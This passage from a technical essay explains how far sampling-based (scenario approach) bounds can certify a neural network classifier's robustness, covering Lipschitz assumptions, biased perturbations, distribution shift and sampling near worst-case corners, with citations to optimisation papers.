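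A bound that holds for every input requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change. Let the excess error be |Δ̃(x) − Δ(x)| − λ, which is negative where the band contains Δ. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, the most it can change per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any coordinate.

Suppose the excess error reaches a positive value H at some input. It is then positive at every input closer than H/L. If the input is in the interior of the box, these neighbours fill a cube with sides of 2H/L. At a corner, only the part inside the box counts, which is a cube with sides of H/L. This is the least favourable case, and the cube fills a fraction (H/(2rL))^m of the box. The scenario theorem says that the band fails on at most a fraction ε, so

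H ≤ 2rL·ε^(1/m).

With ε = 0.01 and a network with two inputs, the limit is 0.2rL. With 784 inputs it is 1.99rL, because the 784th root of 0.01 is 0.994. To bring the limit back to 0.2rL, ε would have to be 10⁻⁷⁸⁴.

A single query can give a lower limit than 1.99rL. If the band contains Δ at the centre of the box, the excess error there is at most zero. Every other input in the box is within a distance r of the centre, so the excess error is at most rL everywhere, without any random samples. At ε = 0.01, the sampling bound is lower than rL only for boxes with six dimensions or fewer. For 784 dimensions, ε would have to be below 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

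*Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* (2012), by Kanamori and Takeda, focuses on both the size of the worst violation and the probability of violation. It derives an upper bound on the size and shows that a large enough sample brings both the size and the probability below a chosen value. The method also covers unbounded distributions such as the normal distribution.

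Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros generalised the bound in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013). If every ball of radius ρ around a possible value of the random parameter has probability at least g(ρ), the worst violation is at most L times the radius at which g equals ε. For uniform draws from a box, the balls centred at the corners have the lowest probability, so g(ρ) = (ρ/2r)^m, which gives the formula above.

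Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also bound the optimal value, which for a surrogate is the margin. Let λ* be the smallest margin that any permitted affine function can achieve over the whole box. With confidence 1 − η, λ* lies between the fitted λ and λ + 2rL·ε^(1/m), where L must now hold for every permitted choice of coefficients. This works well with one input. For max(0, x) on [−1, 1], with slopes limited to between 0 and 1, L is at most 1, and about 1,120 samples place λ* within 0.02 of the fitted value at ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001. But the required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and they write that this appears to be inherent when bounding the optimal value through scenario programmes.

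They give a simple example in which the scenario solution practically never satisfies all the constraints. The task is to make x as large as possible subject to x ≤ d for every d between 0 and 1, so the answer is 0. A scenario programme returns the smallest sampled d, which is above 0 with probability one however many samples are drawn. The fit to max(0, x) behaves the same way. Random draws have zero probability of landing exactly on −1, 0 or 1, so the fitted λ falls short of 0.25 with probability one, although the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows.

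A trustworthy value of L requires the weights or some other knowledge of how the network was built, which an analyst with only query access doesn't have. In the first example, L is 4/r, but an estimate from the samples would be zero because the error is zero at every sampled input. Someone who knows a Lipschitz constant for Δ itself may not need a surrogate, since local robustness follows from one query if Δ(x̂) plus r times that constant is negative. The surrogate helps only if the constant for the error is much smaller than the constant for Δ.

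### Perturbations that are not uniform

Some disturbances that don't come from an attacker behave much like uniform noise. When software stores an image with fewer brightness levels, engineers often model the rounding error as uniform. Franceschi and colleagues used their formula to predict how coarsely VGG-19's inputs could be rounded, and compared the predictions with measurements on 8,000 ImageNet photographs. Most photographs kept their label with as few as three bits. A guarantee about 99 per cent of the box is suitable for this kind of disturbance.

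Other disturbances have structure. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It changed a network's label for a photograph without visibly changing the picture. Uniform sampling would almost never produce such a pattern.

Even a slight bias in the noise matters in high dimensions. Suppose each pixel moves in its harmful direction with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the size of the change is still uniform. Each pixel shifts by only 0.05r on average, but with 784 equal slopes these shifts together move the score by 2.4 standard deviations. An affine classifier that fails on 1 per cent of uniform noise would fail on more than half of the biased noise.

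A bound for the new distribution therefore needs some limit on how much it differs from the original. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which applies scenario optimisation to storage supplied by electric cars, notes that provable guarantees are extremely difficult to obtain without some connection between the two distributions.

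One possible connection between the two distributions is that the new one is never more than C times as dense as the sampling distribution. No set of inputs can then become more than C times as likely, so the failure rate is at most Cε. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2024) studies this case with an argument based on rejection sampling, a method of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. For a fixed surrogate with C = 2, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, its formula requires 1,674 samples to certify λ. Setting the error rate to ε/C and using the exact sum requires 1,379.

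For images, C is usually enormous. The 55 per cent bias multiplies the peak density by 1.1 for each pixel, so with 784 pixels C is 1.1⁷⁸⁴, or about 3 × 10³².

The bound is more useful when the analyst can list the likely distributions in advance. Madhusudanarao and Singh show that, when the list and the set of inputs are both finite, the best sampling density at each input is proportional to the highest density that any listed distribution gives it. C is then at most the length of the list. A simpler version is to toss a coin before every draw to choose between uniform and biased noise. Neither distribution's density is ever more than twice that of the mixture, so 1,379 queries certify a single margin for both.

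Two distributions can also be related by how far inputs must move to turn one into the other. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that achieves this. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) bounds the failure rate for every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance. Its solution must tolerate adversarial changes of a chosen size ρ around each sample, and the bound gains a term that depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein distance to ρ. The ratio appears because, by Markov's inequality, if inputs move by w on average, at most a fraction w/ρ of them move further than ρ.

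The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes an earlier sample bound by Erdoğan and Iyengar for distributions that are close in the Prohorov metric, which also accounts for how far inputs move. Their method enforces the constraint at every point within a fixed distance of each sample, so the problem again has infinitely many constraints, as Madhusudanarao and Singh point out.

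The biased noise is close to uniform in the sense that moving each pixel of a uniform draw by at most 0.1r can produce a biased draw. If the band held throughout a box of radius 0.1r around each sampled input, the guarantee would carry over to the biased noise with the same ε. But queries can't check every point of these 784-dimensional boxes. If a Lipschitz constant L were known, the analyst could add 0.1rL to λ instead of checking the boxes.

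### Sampling where an attacker would look

Drawing corners at random helps very little, because a random corner has roughly as many harmful changes as helpful ones. If every coordinate is r above or below the centre with equal probability, the standard deviation of the score rises to r‖c‖₂. For 784 equal slopes, the maximum is then 28 standard deviations away instead of 48.

Sampling close to the surrogate's maximising corner is more informative. If every coordinate in the first example is drawn between 0.5r and r above the centre, nearly all draws have u close to 0.75, where Δ is about +0.4, so the first few queries reveal the failure. If the network had answered correctly on 688 such draws, the analyst could have claimed that it is right on 99 per cent of this smaller cube. But the cube occupies only 1/4⁷⁸⁴ of the original box, and the claim would not cover the neighbourhoods of other corners.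 It would not guarantee a correct answer at the maximising corner either, because the maximum of an affine score over the smaller cube is again 48 standard deviations from its value at the cube's centre.

Inputs found by an attack can supplement the random sample but not replace it. After setting λ from 688 fresh samples, the analyst may raise it to cover the errors at any other inputs, however they were chosen. The wider band contains the narrower one, so the PAC guarantee still holds, and the robustness test becomes harder to pass. In the first example, the surrogate predicts −0.5 at the maximising corner and the network returns +1.5. Raising λ from 0 to 2 lifts the band's upper edge to +1.5 there, so the network correctly fails the test, but the same query reveals nothing in the version with the hidden neuron.

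Another way to test the extrapolation is to compare the surrogate with the network at several points on the line from the centre to the maximising corner. A gap that grows towards the corner suggests that the slopes fitted to random samples don't hold further out. Close agreement supports the surrogate only along that line.

A bound for every input is practical when a few settings describe the whole perturbation, such as the rotation and brightness of a picture. The box then has two dimensions instead of 784, and 688 random samples limit the excess error to 0.2rL at ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, where r is half the range of each rescaled setting. A regular grid with ten values per setting needs only 100 queries and limits the excess error to 0.1rL with certainty, because no combination is further than 0.1r from a queried one.
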